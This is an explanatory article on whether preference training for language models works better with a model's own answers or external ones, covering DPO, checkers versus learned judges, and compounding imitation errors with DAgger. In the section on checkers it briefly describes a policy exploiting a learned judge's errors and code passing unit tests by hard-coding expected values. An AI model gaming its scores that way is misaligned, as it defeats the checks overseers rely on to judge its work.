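# Why training on a model's own outputs matters more when correctness is checkable

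## Self-generated data, external data and checkable answers

A language model is a program that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, then draws one and appends it. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then train it further, which is called post-training, to answer questions, write code that runs or keep to a certain manner. Post-training needs example answers, which people, other models or the model being trained can write. In 2024, several research groups published conflicting results on how much the choice matters.

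The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_T$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $T$ the number of tokens in the answer, and $\theta$ the model's adjustable numbers. Each $p_t$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $t$, given the prompt and all earlier tokens. The probability of the answer is the product of these, so a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 has probability 0.36. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, where the prompt plus the text so far is a state and the next token is an action. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state, so a language model is a policy. Each token also becomes part of the next state, so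 an odd early token can lead to text unlike anything in the training data.

### Imitation, comparison and reward

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate finished answers to prompts by raising the probability of each token in an answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Preference training uses preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one. It compares whole answers rather than single tokens, and it teaches the model what to avoid as well as what to produce.

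In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a reward model, a separate model that developers train on human comparisons. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts this with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a function returns a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Developers use this second method heavily to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

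These methods differ in who writes the answers and in how much feedback each answer gets, and the two can be chosen separately. The AI company Thinking Machines uses chess to illustrate this in its post *On-Policy Distillation*. A novice who plays without a coach gets feedback on positions from their own play, but only one result per game. Watching a grandmaster shows the novice a strong move every turn, but in positions that novices rarely reach. A teacher who graded every move of the novice's own games would give frequent feedback on positions the novice does reach.

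### The DPO objective

Many experiments on the source of training answers use direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a way to learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Training lowers the following quantity, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

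- $y_w$ is the better answer to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the worse one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy as it stood at the start. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the probability that $\pi_\theta$ gives to an answer $y$, divided by the probability that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives to it. It exceeds 1 for an answer that training has made more likely.
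- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that $y_w$ is the better answer.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the policy moves from the reference model.

For example, with a single pair and $\beta=1$, the reference model might give the better answer a probability of 0.10 and the worse answer 0.20. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and have far smaller probabilities, but the formula uses only the ratios of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's. The policy starts equal to the reference model, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)=0.5$, and the loss is $-\log 0.5\approx 0.69$. If training raises the better answer to 0.20 and lowers the worse one to 0.10, the ratios become 2 and 0.5, the difference between their logarithms is 1.39, $\sigma(1.39)=0.8$, and the loss falls to 0.22.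 With $\beta=0.1$, the same shift would lower the loss only to 0.63, and the policy would have to move much further to reach 0.22. A smaller $\beta$ therefore allows the policy to move further from its starting point.

The pair also has less influence as the policy learns to rank it correctly. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update's weight is $\sigma$ of the reversed difference. In this example, the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

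The loss depends on the gap between the answers, not on the level of either. If the better answer's probability had fallen from 0.10 to 0.08 and the worse one's from 0.20 to 0.04, the loss would again be 0.22. Lambert notes that DPO tends to lower the probability of both answers in a pair, and the probability they lose has to go to answers outside the pair.

The formula comes out of reinforcement learning. The usual aim there is to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the reference model. The best policy for that aim multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

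$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\rho(y)+\log Z(x)\big]$$

where $\rho(y)$ is now the best policy's probability for the answer divided by the reference model's, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, which is very expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, and what remains is the expression inside $\sigma$.

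The loss does not depend on who wrote the two answers, so a researcher can change the source of the pairs and keep the algorithm fixed. Rafailov and colleagues' standard recipe samples both answers from the reference model and asks people to label them, but they expected practitioners to reuse public datasets. When the model behind such a dataset was unavailable, they first trained the reference model on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

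### How much of the data is the model's own

Self-generated data, called on-policy data in the literature, consists of training answers sampled from the model being trained or from the version it started from. External data, or off-policy data, consists of answers written by people or other models. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, is external for almost any model trained on it because its answers come from a pool of models ranging from GPT-4 to small open ones. Lambert reports that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 took the preferred answers from an outside model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answers from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

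"The model's own answers" can mean different things depending on when the answers are sampled. The procedure that takes the least compute samples answers once from the starting model, labels them, and trains on that fixed set while the policy moves away from the starting model. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) built its on-policy pairs this way. The procedure that takes the most compute samples new answers from the current policy at every update.

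Sampling from a slightly older version of the model falls between these. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, described the whole range with one number, $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. They compared $s=\infty$ (the starting model generates every answer), several values from 5 to 100, and $s=1$. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, used a coarser version with two rounds of training, where the self-generated answers in the second round came from the model produced by the first. In large reinforcement learning systems, some data comes from older weights because of how the systems are engineered. The system behind *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) keeps the data nearly current by sending new weights to the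 text-generating machines without pausing them.

Papers differ on which data counts as on-policy. Zhao and colleagues count answers replayed from earlier versions of a model as off-policy, following the strict usage in reinforcement learning, while Li and Khashabi count samples from the starting model as on-policy. The RLHF Book's glossary, *Definitions*, records both usages. "Offline" can also mislead, because it describes a dataset that stays fixed during training, whatever its source. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline condition used the starting model's own answers, so their comparison tests how fresh self-generated data needs to be and includes no external data.

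### Checkers, learned judges and two senses of "checkable"

Every preference pair needs a label, and every sampled answer in reinforcement learning needs a score. A checker supplies these by testing correctness directly. It matches a final answer against a key, runs unit tests on code or verifies a formal proof. A learned judge, which is a reward model or a language model with suitable instructions, estimates how good an answer is. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes checkers as cheap and notes that they give the same score every time. Because a learned judge only estimates quality, a policy under training can find answers that score well only through the judge's errors. However, learned judges can be used more widely than checkers, since they can score any text.

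"Checkable" can mean that a task has an objectively correct answer, or that a checker actually supplied the training labels. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) shows how easily the two can be confused. It calls a task verifiable if a definitive ground truth exists, and it assigns learned or human rewards to tasks with subjective criteria such as creativity, as if the kind of task determined where the labels came from.

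Lanchantin and colleagues matched their labelling method to the type of task. For mathematics, they used a program called Math-Verify to compare each final answer with a reference, and paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one. For ordinary chat requests, they scored the attempts with a reward model and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest. Li and Khashabi also sorted their test prompts into objective tasks (mathematics and coding) and open-ended ones (creative writing and personal recommendations), but they used no checker, even for mathematics. They labelled all of their training pairs with a single reward model and used a language model to judge the results.

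Objective tasks differ in how completely a checker can assess them. Lambert gives the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20, where a line of code can compare the model's answer with the correct one, 77. The program needs an answer key and must treat 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. Kim, in *Rethinking verifiability*, separates such problems, which someone can check only with privileged information, from coding tasks that come with their own tests. Matching a final answer cannot check a proof written in English, so Lanchantin and colleagues removed proof questions from their data. A learned model can also help check objective answers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that model-based verifiers beat plain Math-Verify by 2.0% on average on science and mathematics tasks.

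Lambert's example of a coding task is to write a function that returns the $n$th Fibonacci number. Three unit tests check the values at 0, 1 and 10. The short recursive solution in the book passes them all, but it would call itself about 40 billion times to compute the 50th number. A function with the three expected values hard-coded would also pass. The tests check only whether the code gives the right output on those three inputs, not whether it is fast, readable or correct on other inputs.

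A program can check less of a summary. It can count the words and check whether each figure appears in the original. Accuracy is still objective, since a careful reader can usually tell whether a sentence misstates the source, but no simple program can test it. Which points belong in the summary depends partly on what the reader wants. One common compromise is a rubric. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes it, the developer breaks quality down into explicit criteria, a language model judges each one, and the program combines the judgments into a score. The criteria are fixed and open to inspection, but a learned judge still applies them.

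A program can check almost nothing that matters in a poem. Lambert prints two replies to a request for a short poem about a goldfish, one of eight lines and one of fourteen. A program can count the lines and confirm that there is a goldfish, but it cannot establish which poem is better, and two people who read a lot of poetry might disagree without either being mistaken. A task is subjective when informed people can reasonably prefer different answers, and their disagreement adds noise to the labels. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a simple formal statement of this, in which an efficient checker for a task without subjective disagreement yields labels without this noise, while labels from human preferences vary between raters in proportion to the disagreement.

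Li and Khashabi found that the better source of training answers depended on the kind of task. It is not obvious why the source should matter when a label already marks the better of two answers, or why it should matter differently for an equation than for a poem. The reason might be that a model's errors accumulate as it continues from its own earlier tokens, that checking an answer is easier than producing one, or that the data contains a particular range of answers. The first explanation could apply whoever supplied the labels, but the second requires a checker, or a judge accurate enough to replace one. This difference matters for oversight because developers rely on checkers for some of a model's behaviour and on learned judges for much of the rest, and both have to keep working while training changes what the model writes.

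## Comparisons that change only the source of the preference data

A fair test of where training answers should come from changes only their source. Several of the studies that began the argument in 2024 also changed the training algorithm. They compared DPO on a fixed dataset with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the current policy writes new answers and a reward model scores them. When PPO does better, the cause could be the new answers, the reward model or the algorithm.

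### The dispute of 2024

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which DPO and PPO can produce different policies. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model never generates the third, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero, even if the first answer's probability has fallen too. A policy that gives the first answer a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore minimises the loss, although the third answer appears in no preference pair. PPO puts all the probability on the first answer, because its penalty for diverging from the reference model is infinite for an answer that model never generates.

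On real data the difference was smaller and uneven. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with both algorithms on five preference datasets. PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs that DPO used. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It was 2.9 points ahead in coding and 1.3 ahead in reasoning, but 2.5 behind in truthfulness and almost level on instruction following. PPO led in coding on all five datasets, but most of its reasoning lead came from one, where it was 5.4 points ahead. The PPO models were also far more likely to show their working on mathematics problems, which might explain their lead in reasoning.

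Li and Khashabi drew their hypothesis partly from this study. They noticed that PPO helped most on grade-school mathematics and did about as well as DPO on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They proposed that self-generated data helps mainly where answers are objectively right or wrong. However, MMLU is a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so its answers can be checked too. The contrast they noticed is between reasoning and recall.

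*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used one loss function throughout, a close relative of DPO called IPO, and varied only the answers used for training. In the online runs, the current policy wrote the answers and a preference model labelled them. The offline runs used a fixed dataset. A larger preference model scored the results in place of human judges. The tasks were summarisation, helpful conversation, harmless conversation and ordinary chatbot requests, with no mathematics or code. For the same amount of drift from the starting model, online training generally gave better answers, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. The lead was smaller for chatbot requests and harmlessness.

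These runs are weak evidence that self-generated data helps on subjective tasks too, because the offline data was barely external. Tang and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on both answers from every pair, so the fixed dataset resembled the starting model's own writing. Their comparison therefore mostly tests whether it helps to keep the data fresh as the model changes. In one follow-up, they saved every answer from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training in the original order reproduced the online run, and a little shuffling did no harm. When the same answers and labels were put in random order, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on chatbot requests.

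Better answers did not make up for the mismatch. Tang and colleagues built another fixed dataset from the finished online policy, whose answers were much better, but a model trained on it improved only slightly. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that fresh samples matter more when the starting model rarely writes the best answers. In one test, the best answer was the shortest possible, which the starting model rarely wrote. In another, it was of average length for the dataset, which the model wrote often. The researchers varied how many answers the policy generated between refreshes, so larger batches meant staler data. Stale data slowed learning in the short-answer test but made little difference in the average-length test. A program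 can measure length equally well in both tests, so checkability cannot explain the difference.

### A four-way test in mathematics

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) kept DPO fixed while changing the source of the preference pairs, though only for mathematics. The researchers trained two sizes of the Baichuan2 model on problems from MATH, a dataset of competition questions. For the self-generated pairs, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst after being shown the standard solution. For the external pairs, the better answer was the dataset's own solution and the worse one came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model. They also tried both mixed arrangements, in which one answer was self-generated and the other external. GPT-4 then graded the trained models' solutions from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage that earned full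 marks, averaged over two mathematics tests.

| Better answer | Worse answer | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Self-generated | Self-generated | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| External | Self-generated | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Self-generated | External | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| External | External | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Self-generated pairs gave the best result for both models. The lead over fully external pairs was 10.3 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger.

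Yan and colleagues explain this by how DPO treats unlikely answers. They differentiate the loss and find that its sensitivity to the worse answer's probability, divided by its sensitivity to the better answer's, has the size

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the better answer has probability 0.12 and the worse one 0.02, a small change in the worse answer's probability moves the loss six times as much as the same change in the better answer's. The ratio grows as the worse answer becomes rarer. Training then does little except lower that answer's probability, and the freed probability goes to answers outside the pair. This happens sooner with external answers, which usually start out unlikely. The imbalance exists only in raw probabilities, since the loss is equally sensitive to the two log probabilities. Still, the measurements fit this explanation, because the probability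 of the worse answers fell most slowly when both answers were self-generated.

The design leaves open a simpler explanation. In every external pair, the better and worse answers came from different sources. A model can lower the loss on such pairs by learning to tell the dataset's solutions from Qwen's, without learning what makes a solution correct. This shortcut is mostly unavailable in self-generated pairs, where both answers come from the same model. The experiment therefore varies how the pairs are built as well as where the data comes from.

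### The comparison across tasks

Li and Khashabi kept DPO fixed and tested tasks with and without checkable answers. They started from two models with 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's finished assistant, had already been through preference training, while Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT had been through supervised fine-tuning only. For each of the 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, the external pair came from that dataset's answers, written by a pool of 17 models, and the self-generated pair came from answers the starting model wrote. The same reward model, with 27 billion parameters, scored all the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from each source became the pair. Both versions trained for one pass over the same number of pairs with the same settings.

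The study measured results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is a win rate, statistically corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. Another language model sorted the prompts into 16 categories, and the study used four of them. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, self-generated data gave a higher win rate than external data by 5.72 points in mathematics and 7.02 in coding, but a lower one by 2.85 points in creative writing and 3.29 in personal recommendations. The study's hypothesis was that the open-ended tasks would show almost no difference, so it did not predict external data's lead there.

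The two sources produced nearly equal results across all 805 prompts. Li and Khashabi repeated the overall comparison with HelpSteer2, a second preference dataset, and the gap stayed below one point each time.

| Starting model | Dataset | Before | External | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 24.36 | 27.87 | 27.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.36 | 24.81 | 25.09 |
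| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | UltraFeedback | 8.52 | 14.23 | 15.17 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | HelpSteer2 | 8.52 | 14.74 | 15.26 |

The two sources differ little on these averages, but gains on some tasks may be cancelling losses on others. If so, the mix of prompts in a benchmark could determine which source appears to win, which may partly explain why the 2024 studies disagreed. An equal mixture of the two sources beat either one alone in all four rows.

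### What the win rates measure

A language model judged the results, so the 5.72 points in mathematics mean that the judge preferred the model's answers more often, which does not necessarily mean that more of them were correct. The experiment also cannot show that checkers make self-generated data more valuable, because it did not use any checkers. If the pattern is real, it occurs even when a learned judge supplies every label.

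On the open-ended tasks, the judge may also have favoured models trained on external data. UltraFeedback's pool of models includes GPT-4, and the evaluation used a GPT-4 model as both judge and opponent. Language models tend to rate their own writing higher, a bias that Li and Khashabi acknowledge. A model trained on GPT-4's stories might therefore win more comparisons because its prose resembles the judge's. This resemblance would matter less in mathematics, where a judge can at least compare final answers.

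The pairs may also have differed in the quality gap between their two answers. Li and Khashabi made each self-generated pair from the best and worst of *N* answers, whereas each external pair came from only two answers. *N* was four in a related test. If it was also above two in the main comparison, the self-generated pairs had a wider quality gap than two answers would have given.

Each category also has few prompts. The benchmark's 805 prompts are split among sixteen categories, an average of about 50 each, and the paper reports the four gaps without error bars. Assuming 50 prompts, a win rate near 28% and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results on the same prompt, the 95% margin on the difference between the models is roughly 12 points either way, wider than any of the four gaps. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take about 860 prompts in one category, more than the whole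 benchmark contains. The larger gaps in mathematics and coding would need about 240 and 160 prompts. The judge reports probabilities rather than plain wins, which narrows the margin somewhat, but the losses in creative writing and recommendations are still weakly supported.

Li and Khashabi also ran eight benchmarks that a program can grade, and these do not show the pattern. The average scores for the two sources differ by less than half a point in all four combinations of model and dataset. External data did better in three of the four combinations on IFEval, which tests whether an answer follows precise, checkable instructions. None of the eight mainly tests mathematics or coding, so the results do not contradict the gains there, but they suggest that a checkable answer is not enough to make self-generated data better. The relevant feature that mathematics and coding share may be long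 chains of reasoning.

The advantage of self-generated data might simply grow with the length of the answer. To test this, Li and Khashabi grouped their results by answer length and computed 95% intervals by bootstrapping (recomputing the result many times on random resamples of the data). The relative performance of self-generated data did not improve as answers got longer, either in mathematics and coding or in the two open-ended categories. Li and Khashabi concluded that the type of task matters more than length.

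This counts against the simplest version of the idea that errors build up token by token, which predicts a larger advantage for longer answers. But it is not a strong test, because grouping answers by length splits categories that may already be small. The groups also depend on what each trained model wrote, so the same prompt can fall into a short group for one model and a long group for the other. And a long answer to an easy question may contain fewer steps that can go wrong than a short answer to a hard one. A better test would give both models problems that need a known number of steps.

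### The model's stage of training

Sun and colleagues found much larger differences between models than the overall gaps in Li and Khashabi's results, and they attribute these differences to how far each model's training had progressed. Of their three starting models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) had been through supervised fine-tuning only. Each model went through two rounds of DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, with either external or self-generated pairs in each round, which gives four possible sequences. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled the pairs from both sources.

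The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the change from the previous round in brackets.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| External | None | 27.73 (+3.14) | 20.77 (+12.65) | 5.97 (+0.16) |
| Self-generated | None | 34.04 (+9.45) | 13.70 (+5.58) | 4.21 (−1.60) |
| External | External | 27.83 (+0.10) | 23.77 (+3.00) | 6.44 (+0.47) |
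| External | Self-generated | 40.57 (+12.84) | 33.28 (+12.51) | 4.92 (−1.05) |
| Self-generated | External | 36.36 (+2.32) | 22.22 (+8.52) | 5.73 (+1.52) |
| Self-generated | Self-generated | 44.52 (+10.48) | 19.16 (+5.46) | 5.55 (+1.34) |

Sun and colleagues found that in the first round, self-generated data was about three times as effective as external data for Llama-3, but about 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. After one round of external data, however, Zephyr gained more from a round of self-generated data (12.51 points) than from another round of external data (3.00 points). Phi-2 did better with external data throughout.

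Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the earlier stage, the model has not yet learned what the judge rewards, seldom writes good answers, and improves most with varied data. In the later stage, it already writes reasonably good answers and improves most with high-quality ones. On this account, Llama-3 began in the later stage, Zephyr entered it after a round of training on external data, and Phi-2 never reached it.

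One experiment trained Zephyr on preference pairs written by Llama-3, to separate the effect of the answers' properties from the effect of who wrote them. Llama-3's answers were less varied than UltraFeedback's and of higher quality. In the first round, they added 5.41 points, almost the same as Zephyr's own answers. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, they added 8.55 points, compared with 3.00 from more UltraFeedback and 12.51 from Zephyr's own answers. Much of the benefit of self-generated data in the later stage therefore seems to come from qualities that another model's answers can share. The remaining four points might come from Zephyr having written the answers itself, although its answers could differ from Llama-3's in other ways.

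Sun and colleagues also give a test for which stage a model is in. For each prompt, the preference model compares the model's own answers with the external ones. If the model's answers win more than half of the comparisons, it is in the later stage and should train on its own answers. Llama-3 won 62% at the start, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. After a round of training on external data, Zephyr won 66%. The test picked the better source in most cases, but it failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers, when Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons but external data still helped it more.

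Two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, stayed below half and did better with external data each time, as the rule predicts. Results were less consistent with SLiC-HF, another preference-training method, where Llama-3's score fell from 28.88 to 12.66 when a round of self-generated data followed a round of external data.

### Task type against training stage

Both studies used Llama, in versions 3 and 3.1, and the results are close enough to compare. The starting scores were 24.59 and 24.36, and external data raised them to 27.73 and 27.87. The disagreement is almost entirely in the self-generated runs, where the score rose to 34.04 in Sun and colleagues' experiment but only to 27.28 in Li and Khashabi's.

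The two studies used different model versions, labelling models and values of DPO's $\beta$. Sun and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 and Li and Khashabi set it to 0.1, with the same learning rate. The smaller value lets the policy move much further from the reference model, and self-generated data may benefit more from this. Whatever the cause, the 6.8-point difference between the two self-generated runs is about as large as the gain that Li and Khashabi found in coding. Li and Khashabi warn that they might have missed the best settings.

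Task type cannot be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues used the same prompts and judges for every model, yet the better source of preference data differed between models and, for Zephyr, between rounds. These results are also firmer than those for separate tasks because they use all 805 prompts. The rough calculation above gives a margin of about 3 points for that many prompts, and Zephyr's gaps were 7.1 points in the first round and 9.5 after external training. The margin leaves out variation between training runs, but Zephyr's reversal is still hard to dismiss.

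The stage account is also incomplete, because it assigns a model to one stage for all tasks. If Li and Khashabi's result is real, the same model with the same history learned more from its own answers in mathematics and more from external answers in creative writing. The finding for mathematics and coding has some independent support from the coding gains that Ivison and colleagues saw on all five datasets and from Yan and colleagues' four-way test, although each has a different confound. The finding for creative writing and recommendations is less secure, because it rests on two gaps of about 3 points and a judge that may have favored one side's style.

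The two accounts may describe the same thing. Sun and colleagues point out that the stage depends on the external data and the preference model as well as on the policy. The stage reflects how the model's answers compare with the available alternatives, and this can differ by task. A model that wrote better proofs than those in UltraFeedback's pool, but worse stories, would be in the later stage for mathematics and the earlier one for fiction.

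Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples helped most when the starting model rarely wrote good answers, whereas Sun and colleagues' weaker models gained little from their own samples. The results may differ because of how often the policy wrote new answers. Sun and colleagues sampled once per round, and a weak model's single batch contains few good answers to learn from. Tajwar and colleagues refreshed the samples throughout training, so the policy could approach a distant target in small steps.

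A direct test would be to calculate Sun and colleagues' win share for each task type, before and after a round of external data, and then train on each source separately. If the share predicts the better source equally well for mathematics and stories, task type matters only because models are further along in some tasks than in others. If self-generated data still does better in mathematics when the shares are equal, something about mathematical answers must explain the difference.

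## How small errors add up when a model leaves its training examples

One possible explanation is that mistakes accumulate, because a model continues from its own earlier tokens. Researchers first studied this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning applied to text.

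*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to stop at yellow lights from recordings of a human driver. A driver who is braking in the recordings was almost always braking a moment earlier, so the car learns to repeat its last action. This rule predicts the recordings very well, but on the road, one mistaken touch of the brake leads the car to keep braking, and its behavior moves further from anything the driver did with each step.

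This is a case of covariate shift, where a learner's inputs change but the right response to each input stays the same. Here the learner itself causes the shift. Its error rate on held-out recordings can be tiny, but those recordings contain only situations the expert got into.

### From one mistake to a quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Let $H$ be the horizon, the number of steps in the task. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate, the probability that it departs from the expert's action in the states that the expert visits. Suppose that each correct step earns one point, and that after its first mistake the learner never finds its way back and earns nothing more. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation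 Learning*, give a short version of the argument:

- The learner makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, which is at most $\varepsilon$.
- That mistake costs the $H-t+1$ points still available.
- Adding up the cost over every possible $t$ gives the expected loss:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}\;\le\;\varepsilon H^2$$

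The bound grows with the square of $H$ because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a first mistake and more points to lose afterward. The learner cannot lose more than $H$ points, so the full bound is the smaller of $H$ and $\varepsilon H^2$.

If only the final result counts, as when a checker compares an answer with a key, the whole task is worth one point. A mistake at step 3 then costs the same as a mistake at step 900, and the expected loss is at most the chance of making any mistake at all:

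$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\;\le\;\varepsilon H$$

The table gives exact values for mistakes that occur independently at a constant rate.

| Error rate per step | Steps | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected steps lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 63.2% | 368 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 9.5% | 48 |

A model with an error rate of 0.001 per step has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake over 1,000 steps. At a rate of 0.0001, the chance is about 10%. At that lower rate, lengthening a task from 100 steps to 1,000 makes failure nearly ten times as likely. If every step after the first mistake is lost, the expected number of lost steps grows almost a hundredfold, because each failure also tends to ruin more steps in a longer task.

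Quadratic growth does occur in some tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, in which the learner predicts each output from the one before. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ when the previous output is correct, the expected number of mistakes when the learner runs on its own outputs is

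$$\frac{H}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2}$$

A learner that errs once per thousand steps when given correct inputs would get about 284 of 1,000 steps wrong when working from its own earlier outputs. This figure assumes a chain of yes-or-no outputs in which one error reverses every later output until another error corrects them.

Such examples assume a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ and show how badly it can perform, but they don't show that a learner would end up with that policy. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's own example, behaviour cloning needs only one demonstration to match the expert.

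### DAgger

The classical remedy is to collect training data in the states that the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that does this in rounds:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy attempt the task, and save every state it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
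3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In an optional variant, the expert controls a random share of the steps in early rounds, because a poor first policy acting alone may mostly visit states that later policies will never reach.

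Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A human demonstrated the steering, and the learner saw only the screen image. Under behaviour cloning, adding more laps of human driving did not reduce falls, because the laps were all very similar and included no recoveries. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, DAgger's policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger learned how because its early policies got stuck and the expert then labelled those states.

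Their third test, reading handwritten words, is the closest to text generation. The learner identified one letter at a time and used its guess at the previous letter as a clue. It identified 82% of characters correctly without that clue, 83.6% with behaviour cloning and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain may be modest because, as Ross and colleagues note, earlier guesses affect only a small part of the input. When a language model writes a long answer, its earlier choices make up most of the input.

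### Recoverability

DAgger's guarantee depends on the recoverability parameter $u$, which is the most that a single departure from the expert's action can add to the total loss if the expert controls every later step. A small $u$ means that mistakes are easy to repair. If a driver drifts towards the edge of the road and an expert takes the wheel, the car loses a second or two. If the car has already gone over a cliff, the expert can do nothing, and $u$ is close to $H$.

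Ross and colleagues' proof compares a series of runs in which control passes from the learner to the expert. In run $k$, the learner controls the first $k$ steps and the expert controls the rest, so run 0 is all expert and run $H$ is all learner. Run $k$ differs from the run before it only in who controls step $k$. The learner departs from the expert's action there with some probability $\varepsilon_k$, and the departure costs at most $u$ because the expert controls everything that follows. Adding up the $H$ differences gives

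$$\text{total loss}\;\le\;u\,\varepsilon_1+u\,\varepsilon_2+\cdots+u\,\varepsilon_H\;=\;uH\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the average error rate in the states that the learner visits. If $u$ does not grow with the length of the task, the bound is linear in $H$. With 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and a cost of at most three steps per mistake, the learner loses at most 3 steps on average, compared with 368 in the table.

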